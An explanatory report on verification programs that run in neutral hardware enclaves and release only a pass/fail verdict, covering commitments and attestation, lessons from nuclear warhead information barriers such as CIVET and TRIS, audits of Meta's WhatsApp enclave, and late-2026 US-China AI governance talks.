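# Jointly agreed verification programs that run in neutral enclaves and release only a verdict

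## What problem does a jointly agreed verification program solve?

A jointly agreed verification program is software that two parties approve together so that one can check a fact about the other's secret data and learn only the answer. In AI governance, the party with the secret data is the *developer*, a company or state laboratory that trains AI models. The party checking it is the *inspector*, which may be a regulator, an auditor or another government. The program runs on the developer's data inside protected hardware that neither party controls alone, and it releases only a *verdict*, usually pass or fail.

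Researchers proposed the design because of a conflict that comes up with almost any rule on AI development. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 or more operations (individual additions or multiplications). A run of that size would take very roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used the same figure as a reporting threshold. The rule is crude, since Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a training run only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. But the limit is a number, so somebody with full access to the developer's records could check compliance.

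The developer can't give the inspector full access. To count the operations, the inspector needs to know which chips ran and for how long, what code they ran, how much data went in and how large the model was. The model consists of its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who copies them has the product. A competitor could learn from the logs and code how to make the next one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company won't publish because it is commercially sensitive. The problem is worse between states, because the inspector is the competitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, lists a "transparency-security tradeoff" among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

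An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the simplest form of the solution. One actor runs agreed code on its private data and shows the result to the other. The other actor can be certain that the right code ran on the right data, though providing that certainty is nearly all of the difficulty.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and enclaves

A *hash function* is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. So two people who each hold a copy of a program can check whether their copies match by reading their hashes, each 64 hexadecimal characters, over the phone.

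Hashing also lets a developer commit to a training log without revealing anything about its contents. The developer gives the inspector only the log's hash, called a *commitment*, and can't later swap the log for a more convenient one, because the replacement would have a different hash. In practice, the developer first picks a long random number r and hands over c = H(r ‖ m), where m is the log, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". If r were left out, an inspector could guess the contents of a short record, hash the guess and see whether it matched. A commitment doesn't show that the log was truthful to begin with.

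A *digital signature* is a short string computed from a message and a private key, which the owner keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key, which the owner publishes, to check that the signature belongs to the message. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. If a manufacturer puts the private key inside a chip and the key never leaves, a valid signature is good evidence that the chip produced the message.

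The administrator of a computer can ordinarily read everything in its memory. An *enclave* (technically, a trusted execution environment) is a part of the computer whose memory the hardware shields even from the administrator. The hardware also records a hash of the software it loads, called the *measurement*, and can sign a report of that hash, called an *attestation*, which someone elsewhere can check. Nvidia offers a version for its AI chips under the name Confidential Computing. A *neutral enclave* is one that neither the developer nor the inspector controls alone. A guarded room of ordinary servers with no outside connection can serve the same purpose.

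### The check from start to finish

With the 10^26 cap as the example, the whole procedure goes roughly like this.

1. The two sides agree on the exact *claim*, here that a particular training run used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also agree on the *verification program*, the code that will decide whether the claim holds, and on the list of answers it may give.
2. Both sides audit the code. The inspector looks for ways in which a run that broke the cap could still pass, and the developer looks for ways in which the program could leak secrets. Each then computes the hash of the final version and keeps it.
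3. The developer commits to the *evidence*, meaning the logs, the training code and copies of the weights saved along the way, by giving the inspector their hashes.
4. The *host*, whoever houses and guards the hardware, loads the program into the enclave.
5. The hardware issues an attestation, and both sides compare the hash in it with the one they kept from the audit. If the two differ, they stop, and no secret has left the developer's hands.
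6. The developer sends the evidence, encrypted, into the enclave. The program checks it against the commitments and counts the operations. It may also do a *replay*: it runs a few sampled stretches of the training again to see whether they give the results in the log.
7. The enclave releases a signed verdict and erases the evidence. Besides pass and fail, the agreed list may include "undecided" and "error".
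8. The two sides act on the verdict. After a pass the developer carries on. After a fail they start whatever procedure their agreement lays down, which is awkward, because the inspector doesn't know what the program found.

The order of these steps matters because the developer commits to its records before anyone knows which stretches the program will sample, so the developer can't tidy up just those stretches. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, equipment in the data centre likewise captures and commits the evidence first, and the evaluation happens later, somewhere else, on random samples from the committed records. Sampling also costs less than repeating the whole training run.

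The verdict covers only the training run that the developer declared. A developer could pass with a modest run in one building while a much larger one goes on in another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), therefore separates checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A program in an enclave mostly helps with the declared uses. It can help detect undeclared ones if its evidence includes a full account of what every chip in a data centre was doing, but it can't find hidden data centres.

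The program also cannot show whether the cap was a sensible rule, since a model may verifiably stay under X operations and still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues leave that question to a separate analysis. The same procedure could be used for other claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests claims such as that the model running on certain chips is one that has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is building tools for this and wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some of the tools are useful for only one claim.

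### Where the proposal comes from

Nuclear inspectors faced a version of this problem with warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) called for work on privacy-preserving checks of AI hardware.

Scher and Thiergart described a recognisable form of this idea for AI in a November 2024 report written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They write that enclaves "could allow only mutually approved code to run" without giving either party access to sensitive data. Unlike the running example, this proposal is for evaluations, which test what a finished model can do and in which each side worries that the other will cheat or steal.

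Scher and Thiergart describe a way to verify a cap on compute, which they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a second data centre that both sides trust. The developer then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The design in this report combines their two suggestions by using mutually approved code to do the compute accounting.

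Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification in July 2025, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features built into the AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- analog sensors, for example power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Enclaves are built into chips, but taps and sensors also produce data that somebody has to analyse without leaking it. One proposal is to analyse it in small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, which would in effect be room-sized neutral enclaves. Similarly, one workable scheme in the Oxford Martin report *Verification for International AI Governance* combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a "mutually verified data center" for privacy-preserving computations.

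The three reports, published within about a year of each other, did not reach their similar conclusions independently, since Scher and Thiergart already cite Baker's work as forthcoming. The reports also share a reservation about security against states. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their report repeats the doubt. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based, tap-based and sensor-based layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

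### What the alternatives ask each side to trust

The easiest alternative is to let developers report on themselves, but then the inspector has to trust the developer for everything. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the US and China all have rules or initiatives that require self-reporting, but that these don't replace external oversight.

A second option is to put people inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, roughly the access of an employee. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR staff have desks and company equipment there and can publish their findings without a veto, though Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. People have a large advantage over a program because they can notice things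 that nobody thought to write it to check. But the developer has to trust them with confidential information, and that trust has limits. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture by default because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

Outsiders have to trust that the evaluators are competent and independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the laboratories, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Even if this is too harsh on METR, the arrangement would be very hard to copy between rival states, because a Chinese evaluator who had read an American company's training code would still know what was in it.

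A third option is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical object that convinces the inspector that a program gave a certain output on committed data, without revealing the data. The inspector needs to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but doesn't need to trust a chip or a guard. Producing such a proof takes many times more computation than running the program itself, and the inspector still has to establish that the committed logs are the real ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes evaluation in a sealed-off computing environment its plan A and zero-knowledge proofs its tentative plan B, for if and when they mature.

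Two sides that use an enclave have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, the secret key inside the chip, the software around the program and whoever guards the building. Security engineers call everything that has to work correctly the *trusted computing base*, and they call the key and circuitry on which the attestations depend the *root of trust*. In return for this trust, the check runs at close to normal speed and nobody has to read the evidence. Whether rivals could accept the hardware is an open question, and some researchers would rather do without it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for a way to record everything that enters and leaves an AI cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust.

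### The political setting in late 2026

Demand for this research began to emerge only in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. In the passage that Gyges quotes, he asks every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators and calls this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Companies now say they accept that outsiders should check their promises, but they are still negotiating how much the outsiders may see.

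Any slowdown also raises the question of whether China would slow down too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes US Vice President Vance, who said when asked about a pause that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The two governments have started to talk, but about smaller steps. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. After the summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign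 Relations, cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought these limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the 16th, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China objected, and on the 19th in Shenzhen Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, as quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US,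 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both sides confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

None of this contains a claim that a program could check. Compliance with a cap of 10^26 operations leaves traces in logs, but compliance with a rule that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions probably leaves no trace in any log that an army would put into an enclave. The Oxford Martin report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI-enabled devices in domains such as weapons, and is more optimistic about large data centres.

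The closest thing to a shared agenda is a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary ways to check them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Embedded evaluators seem to fall under oversight and zero-knowledge proofs under proof. A neutral enclave is harder to place, since it is infrastructure that both sides have to trust, but its attestation also serves partly as a proof. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they want research and development on them that both countries can trust, more testing, and more contact with public authorities and industry.

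## What did nuclear inspectors learn from devices that show only yes or no?

Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories in several countries have built devices that examine a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only a yes or a no. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia have so far done without these devices by counting missiles, submarines and bombers and attributing an agreed number of warheads to each. But Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that a limit on all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check individual weapons, whose designs are highly classified.

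Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, which a detector can sort by energy into a spectrum. The spectrum depends on the isotopes in the object, their mass and their arrangement, so it is good evidence that the object is a warhead, but it also reveals part of the design. An *information barrier* keeps the spectrum from the inspectors. A detector records it, a sealed computer compares it with a criterion both sides agreed on beforehand, and a light shows whether the object passed.

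Both sides have to trust this device, for different reasons. *Authentication* is how the inspectors gain confidence that the light reflects what is really in the container. *Certification* is how the warhead's owner (the "host" in arms-control papers) makes sure that the device reveals nothing else. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, write that either is fairly easy alone. Doing both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. An inspector who goes last could hide a transmitter in it, and an owner who goes last could rig the result. Princeton Engineering (2019) quotes a warning that an owner who also builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

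### Attributes and templates

The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a warhead. In the *attribute* approach, the computer checks a short list of properties against thresholds, for example whether the object contains more than 2 kg of plutonium. This requires no secret reference data, and inspectors can test the computer on unclassified samples. But an attribute check can't distinguish one type of weapon from another, and an owner might be able to build a fake that meets every threshold.

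In the *template* approach, the computer compares the object's spectrum with one recorded earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. However, somebody has to store the template, which is itself secret, and the inspectors need a reason to believe that the reference warhead was real. One solution is to pick that warhead at random from those the owner has deployed on missiles.

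### CIVET and TRIS

Sastre (1988) begins *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* with a scenario he calls totally unrealistic, in which an impartial inspector gets full access to the object, may tell colleagues only one bit, and then loses all memory of the visit. CIVET, which Sastre proposed at Brookhaven National Laboratory, would replace that inspector with a machine that checks a precise statement, such as "there are no more than 7 nuclear warheads in this can". Both countries would negotiate and test the software. It would run on a nearly obsolete personal computer with no hard disk or other memory that survives a loss of power. Every measurement would take the same time, so its duration couldn't reveal anything about the reading.

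Sastre decided who should examine the machine last by comparing what each side stood to lose. A leaked weapon design can never be made secret again, whereas cheating discovered a few days later means only that the inspectors miscounted a few warheads for a few days. So the warhead's owner takes the machine apart before the measurement. The inspectors get it afterwards, carry it home under both countries' seals, and take it apart themselves before accepting the result.

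Brookhaven's CIVET, built in the early 1990s, was a custom circuit board with an Intel 80186 processor and no operating system. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes how the two sides would agree on its software. Each side compiles the same source code with the same compiler version, and they compare the results byte by byte. The inspectors also supply a memory card with a check code for every word of the program, and the processor halts if a word doesn't match. According to Yan and Glaser, US agencies tested CIVET successfully on warheads and components during the 1990s.

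The plan was to negotiate the software jointly, but this mostly did not happen. Brookhaven designed the system, and Russian experts studied it about a decade later. They liked the simple hardware, the detailed documentation and the absence of an operating system. But they noticed that CIVET's software relied on commercial compilers and libraries for which they had no description. A compiler turns human-readable source code into the instructions a processor runs, so two sides can produce identical files with the same compiler and still not know everything in them.

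Sandia National Laboratories developed the template approach further with TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System. A predecessor had shown in 1997, at Los Alamos and at the Pantex weapons plant, that template matching could work without revealing classified information, but it ran on a laptop, which inspectors can't easily examine. TRIS replaced the laptop with two small computers in a welded steel canister (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001, *Trusted Radiation Identification System*). The "red" computer handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one communicates with the operator. A steel plate separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes. During a measurement, only whole-number codes cross the plate, each standing for a fixed message on the display.

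The red computer sorts the spectrum into 17 energy groups and compares them with the template using a standard statistical test. To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and the device computes a hash from both the number and the software. This hash must match the one that an identical device with known-good software produced for the same number. The inspectors can also recognise the canister by the random crystal patterns in its welds, which work like a fingerprint.

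Sandia had set out to build a device that inspectors could check, but later found gaps in its own design. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010), in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, write that the component that sorted the detector's pulses sat outside the protected canister, and that one logic chip held data that the software check didn't cover. They moved the component inside the canister and found a way to read out the chip's data. The readout took considerable work because the manufacturer's own tools were unsuitable for a device that inspectors had to authenticate.

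### What happened when governments tried it together

The Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002) brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Russian scientists, with support from two American laboratories, designed an attribute system called AVNG. It checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, a sign of weapons-grade material. The initiative ended before AVNG was finished, but the two countries completed it under another agreement and demonstrated it in Sarov, Russia, in June 2009, using plutonium reference samples of several kilograms.

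American scientists had shown Russian officials their own system at Los Alamos in August 2000. It needed five computers to confirm six plutonium attributes, as Kütt and Glaser describe in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). Attribute systems were also intended for Mayak, a Russian store for plutonium from dismantled weapons, but Russia eventually decided to convert the plutonium into unclassified forms before storing it there. This removed the need for an information barrier, but Yan and Glaser point out that nobody could then verify that the material had come from warheads.

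The UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to build an information barrier jointly. The two countries designed the hardware around a simple 8-bit microcontroller and published the circuit diagrams and software. Their first prototype tested for cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and they practised on a mock bomb called Odin that contained ordinary gamma sources. A second prototype measured the ratio of plutonium isotopes. The stand-ins let the team work without discussing sensitive material, but as a result the Odin trials tested cooperation and procedure more than the ability to recognise a weapon. Working independently, one of China's weapons institutes completed a system in 2011 that checks six plutonium attributes.

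### Hidden switches and a processor from the 1970s

A barrier can work perfectly in every test on known samples and still give a false answer in the real inspection if it contains a *hidden switch*, which is anything that could selectively change the result. In *Trusted Processor*, the Russian and American weapons scientists Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) argue that complete documentation will expose any switch in the software. This seems optimistic after the experience with CIVET's compilers. They are much less confident about hardware, because the documentation doesn't show the actual silicon and nobody could check it quickly if it did. They write that buying parts from different makers on the open market helps but can't fully guarantee that there is no switch.

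They therefore assume that a switch may exist and try to stop anyone from triggering it. Their processor sits in a shielded housing, and if a sensor detects an intrusion or a possible trigger signal, the device resets and erases its data. They also considered jamming outside signals but decided against it because another transmitter would make both sides more suspicious.

Kütt and Glaser, at Princeton, instead chose a chip so old and simple that a switch is implausible. Their device runs on an Apple IIe, whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. When engineers designed the 6502, nobody had thought of using it to inspect warheads. Hobbyists have since photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, or roughly two typed pages.

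The program uses a template. It merges the gamma spectrum into 12 energy bins and computes

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the inspected object and Tᵢ is the count in the template. The larger χ² is, the less the object resembles the reference, and above an agreed threshold it fails. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, and then the same source with a little caesium-137 added, also 150 times. A threshold of 100 separated the two groups cleanly, with each measurement taking two to three minutes. They chose that number arbitrarily. In a treaty the two sides would have to negotiate it, because genuine warheads of one type also differ slightly with age and manufacture.

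This is good evidence that a very primitive computer is powerful enough for the job, but weaker evidence that rivals would trust one. The test objects were laboratory sources, the Apple needed two newly designed circuit cards, and inspectors would still have to check that a chip labelled 6502 really is one. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy for that.

### Several copies, one chosen at random

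MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure for any device small enough to build in multiple copies. The two sides design the device together and build several identical copies. The owner examines all of them and certifies that none can leak secrets. The inspectors then choose one copy at random for the measurement and take at least one other home, where they can do anything to it. The remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.

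This improves on Sastre's arrangement for the owner, because the copy that the inspectors take apart has never been near a warhead. It also makes cheating risky. Suppose the inspectors use one of ten copies and dismantle another. An owner who has rigged all ten will get caught if the inspectors can recognise the tampering. The owner does best to rig five. The chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and dismantle an honest one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If they dismantle three copies, the owner does best to rig only two, and the chance falls to about 13%. Dismantling copies doesn't help if the inspectors can't detect a switch even in a dismantled device.

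Someone also has to guard the copies at every step, which can be cumbersome and expensive. MacArthur and colleagues concede that, although people often invoke random selection, its practicalities "are not well understood".

### How far three decades of work got

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that nobody had demonstrated a viable system after thirty years of research. They call a system viable if the owner of classified objects would let it measure them and inspectors would have high confidence in the result, perhaps after examining the equipment. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the treaties in force could work without warhead measurements, and no government had to choose between accepting an imperfect device and losing an agreement.

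Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, still call mutual trust in the measurement system a major challenge. In their design for Sandia, the owner supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, the inspectors supply the program that runs on it, and each side reads the result on its own computer. Several of the same researchers also built a third generation of TRIS. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, describe turning the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

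Glaser and other researchers at Princeton had earlier proposed avoiding the electronics altogether. As Yan and Glaser describe it, the owner loads a set of non-electronic detectors with the negative of the image that neutrons would make after passing through a genuine warhead. If the object is genuine, the image and its negative cancel, and the inspectors see nothing of interest. The measurement never records the secret, so it contains nothing that has to be hidden from them. The method was still at the proof-of-principle stage when Yan and Glaser wrote their review.

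### What carries over to AI evidence

An agreed program, a secret input, a very small output and a fixed running time all carry over well from warhead inspection to AI. So does the choice between attributes and templates. "This run used fewer than 10^26 operations" is an attribute with a threshold, and "This is the model that passed the tests" is a template match. Template matching is easier for AI because two copies of a file are identical, while two measurements of the same warhead always differ a little. A cryptographic commitment can therefore stand in for the secret template, and the parties don't have to negotiate what value of χ² counts as a match.

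Nuclear inspection devices run much smaller programs than AI verification would need. A barrier that adds up counts in 12 bins fits on a chip that people can check transistor by transistor, but replaying part of a training run takes modern AI chips, and getting rivals to trust those is a separate problem. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes that powerful hardware neither side fully trusts do the heavy computation, while very small devices do the hashing, the comparing and the gating of outputs. Each side would rely only on chips made in its own country, and the results would have to agree. The idea is similar to Sandia's 2024 design, although nobody has shown that it works against a state.

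The software for AI checks will also change more often than CIVET's. CIVET's designers could put an agreed program on a read-only card and leave it there, because the physics of plutonium stays the same. The system overview calls for checks that people can reprogram without new hardware, because it assumes that rules on AI will change. Both sides would then have to audit every new version.

Sastre's reasoning about who can tolerate delay is weaker for AI, because if inspectors discover cheating only after a forbidden training run has ended, the model already exists. The owner also risks more, since leaked weights give away the whole product, while a leaked spectrum reveals only some information about a warhead. MacArthur and colleagues also rely on reciprocity, arguing that an owner has less reason to abuse its position if it will be the inspector next time. That could hold between the United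 States and China but not between a regulator and a company. An article in War on the Rocks likewise treats arms control as a source of methods for AI rather than a strategic parallel, and calls it conjecture whether monitoring can separate evidence of compliance from secret information when the adversary is a state.

Model weights can also be copied, which makes them harder to authenticate than a warhead. Inspectors can watch a crew lift a warhead off a missile and follow it to the detector. Following a copy of the weights to the enclave proves much less, because the developer may be running a different model elsewhere.

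## How does an enclave prove which program it ran?

Attestation works much like the software check in TRIS, Sandia's warhead-inspection device, but over a network, so the person checking may never see the machine. The chip hashes the software before running it, so the software can't falsify the hash.

### From the chip's key to a signed report

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system of this kind in detail. The system lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their messages on Meta's servers without Meta being able to read them. It runs on AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, AMD's version of an enclave.

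Each of these processors has a unique secret number fused into it. A small security processor on the chip combines this secret with the version numbers of the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs it) to derive a signing key. AMD issues a certificate for this key, a signed statement that it belongs to a genuine AMD chip with that firmware. AMD signs the certificate with an intermediate key, and signs the intermediate key's certificate with its root key. Anyone who has AMD's root public key can check this chain of signatures down to a particular chip's key.

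The next step is to find out what software the chip has loaded. A computer starts in stages: firmware first, then a bootloader, then the kernel (the core of the operating system), and finally the application. In a *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and a protected register accumulates the hashes. If R is the value in the register and s is the next stage, then

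R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(s)).

Software can extend the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. Changing one stage, or the order of the stages, changes the final value, and nobody can feasibly find a later stage that would restore the original value.

On AMD's chips, the security processor hashes the memory pages that hold the initial software to produce a *launch digest*. In Meta's system, the digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's startup settings and a small startup program. The main file system isn't in memory yet, so Meta puts its expected hash inside the startup program, which checks the file system against it. Another program in the file system then checks the application. The launch digest therefore covers the later files only indirectly, through the startup program that begins these checks.

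To get a report, the inspector and the enclave go through these steps:

1. The inspector sends a fresh random number, called a *nonce*.
2. The software in the enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It gives the security processor a hash that covers the nonce and the public key.
3. The security processor writes that hash into a report, together with the launch digest, the firmware versions and the security settings, and signs the report.
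4. The inspector checks the signature and the certificates up to AMD's root key. The inspector also checks that the nonce is the right one, that the firmware is recent enough, and that debugging, which would let the host look inside, is off.
5. The inspector compares the measurement with the reference hash from the audit.

WhatsApp handles the last step differently, because Meta releases a new software image about once a week. A phone accepts any image whose hash Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has recorded in a public log and signed. The phone can't check what the image does, but outside researchers can inspect it afterwards. Two parties who have agreed on one program can be stricter and accept only that program's hash.

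Early versions of Meta's system left out the nonce. Trail of Bits, a security firm Meta hired to audit the system before launch, found the mistake. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and shown the old report to every phone that connected. Meta now includes a random value from the phone in each report.

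The auditors also found that the phone accepted whatever firmware version appeared in the report, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. The phone now takes the version from AMD's certificate, which the firmware can't forge.

### How the evidence gets in

The developer should check the report before sending any secrets, and only the program described in the report should be able to read them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for safety tests on a secret AI model.

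The enclave creates a public key pk and a private key sk, and sk never leaves its protected memory. The developer receives a report that contains pk, compares the measurement with the hash of the trusted program and verifies the signature. It then computes

(k, c) = Encapsulate(pk),

where k is a new encryption key and c is a locked copy of k that only the holder of sk can open. The developer encrypts the model with k and sends it along with c. The enclave recovers k from c using sk, and decrypts the model.

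If the evidence consists of terabytes of logs and saved weights, the developer could encrypt it with a key of its own and deliver it to the host days earlier. After checking the report, the developer would only have to send that key, encrypted under k. Until then, the host cannot read the data. If the host loads a modified program, the hash in the report will not match that of the agreed program, and the developer will not send the key.

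The signed report has to include the enclave's public key. Otherwise the host could pass on a genuine report alongside its own public key, and the developer would encrypt the evidence for the host.

The developer needs a report to confirm that its secrets go only to the agreed program, and the inspector needs one to confirm that the verdict comes from that program. Schnabl and colleagues therefore have the enclave produce another report at the end, containing the result and hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. In a check on a compute cap, the inspector would compare the hash of the evidence with the developer's earlier commitment. Without this final report, someone could present a "pass" from one training run as the verdict on another.

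### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's SGX, an early design, protects a single application in what is called a *process enclave*. The operating system remains outside and can't read the application's memory. SGX had tight memory limits, and developers had to write software specially for it.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX instead protect a *virtual machine*, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates virtual machines and can ordinarily read their memory. In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor encrypts the memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have. AMD's version also stops the hypervisor from swapping pages of memory or restoring old ones. The hypervisor still controls whether the machine runs, so a hostile host can prevent a verdict even if it can't read the evidence.

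Companies prefer confidential virtual machines because they run ordinary software with few changes. They suit two rivals less well, because the rivals have to audit everything behind the hash, and that now includes a whole operating system. A program that only adds up chip-hours from a log could probably fit in a process enclave. Replaying part of a training run is harder, because it needs GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation). Gloria Z (2026) observes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the ideal machine would have no kernel, but that GPUs need a driver and the driver needs a kernel.

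The two sides can at least make the operating system small. Meta removed the network interfaces and all non-essential services from its base image, leaving mainly the kernel, the program that produces reports, a narrow channel to the host and some monitoring. The only extra kernel modules are the GPU drivers.

### Adding GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues ran their tests without GPUs, but a replay would need them to run fast enough. A language model with 8 billion parameters produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second on four processor cores inside an enclave, against 202 per second on an ordinary GPU outside one. The enclave caused little of this slowdown, since four cores without it produced only 2.04 tokens per second.

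An enclave on the main processor doesn't automatically protect data on a GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. Nvidia's H100 therefore has its own key, certificate from Nvidia and measured boot. When Meta's virtual machine starts, it requests a signed report from the GPU and compares the measurements in it with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If the check fails, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise the driver sets up an encrypted link to the GPU, so the host can't read the data sent over it. The GPU also locks its debugging ports and performance counters.

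The inspector can receive the GPU's report bundled with the virtual machine's. Or the inspector can rely on the virtual machine to check the GPU, since the virtual machine's measurement covers the code that does the checking.

Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's virtual machines originally switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested its report. The full audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), describes how an insider could have exploited this with a device that imitated a GPU in confidential mode, recorded the data, and then passed the work to a real GPU in normal mode. The audit marks this problem as resolved.

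The H100 has other limits that Meta can't fix in software. The GPU's main memory isn't encrypted, and neither is NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Meta relies partly on the chip's packaging, the speed of the connections, and the current lack of commercial equipment for tapping NVLink. That may be enough against a dishonest employee, but a state could build its own equipment. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, supports encryption on NVLink.

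Confidential computing now supports several GPUs at once, although Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it didn't. Nvidia describes its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection in the rack, including NVLink.

At an industry conference in June, two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), presented a way to extend protection across several machines. They also described open problems, including how to tie dozens of separately attested chips together so that an attacker can't substitute a different part or relay a report from a genuine chip somewhere else.

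One rack is large enough for sampling but far too small to repeat a whole frontier training run. In a day, 72 chips running at the speed of an H100 could repeat about 1/37,500 of the 10^26-operation run. Rubin chips are faster, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion.

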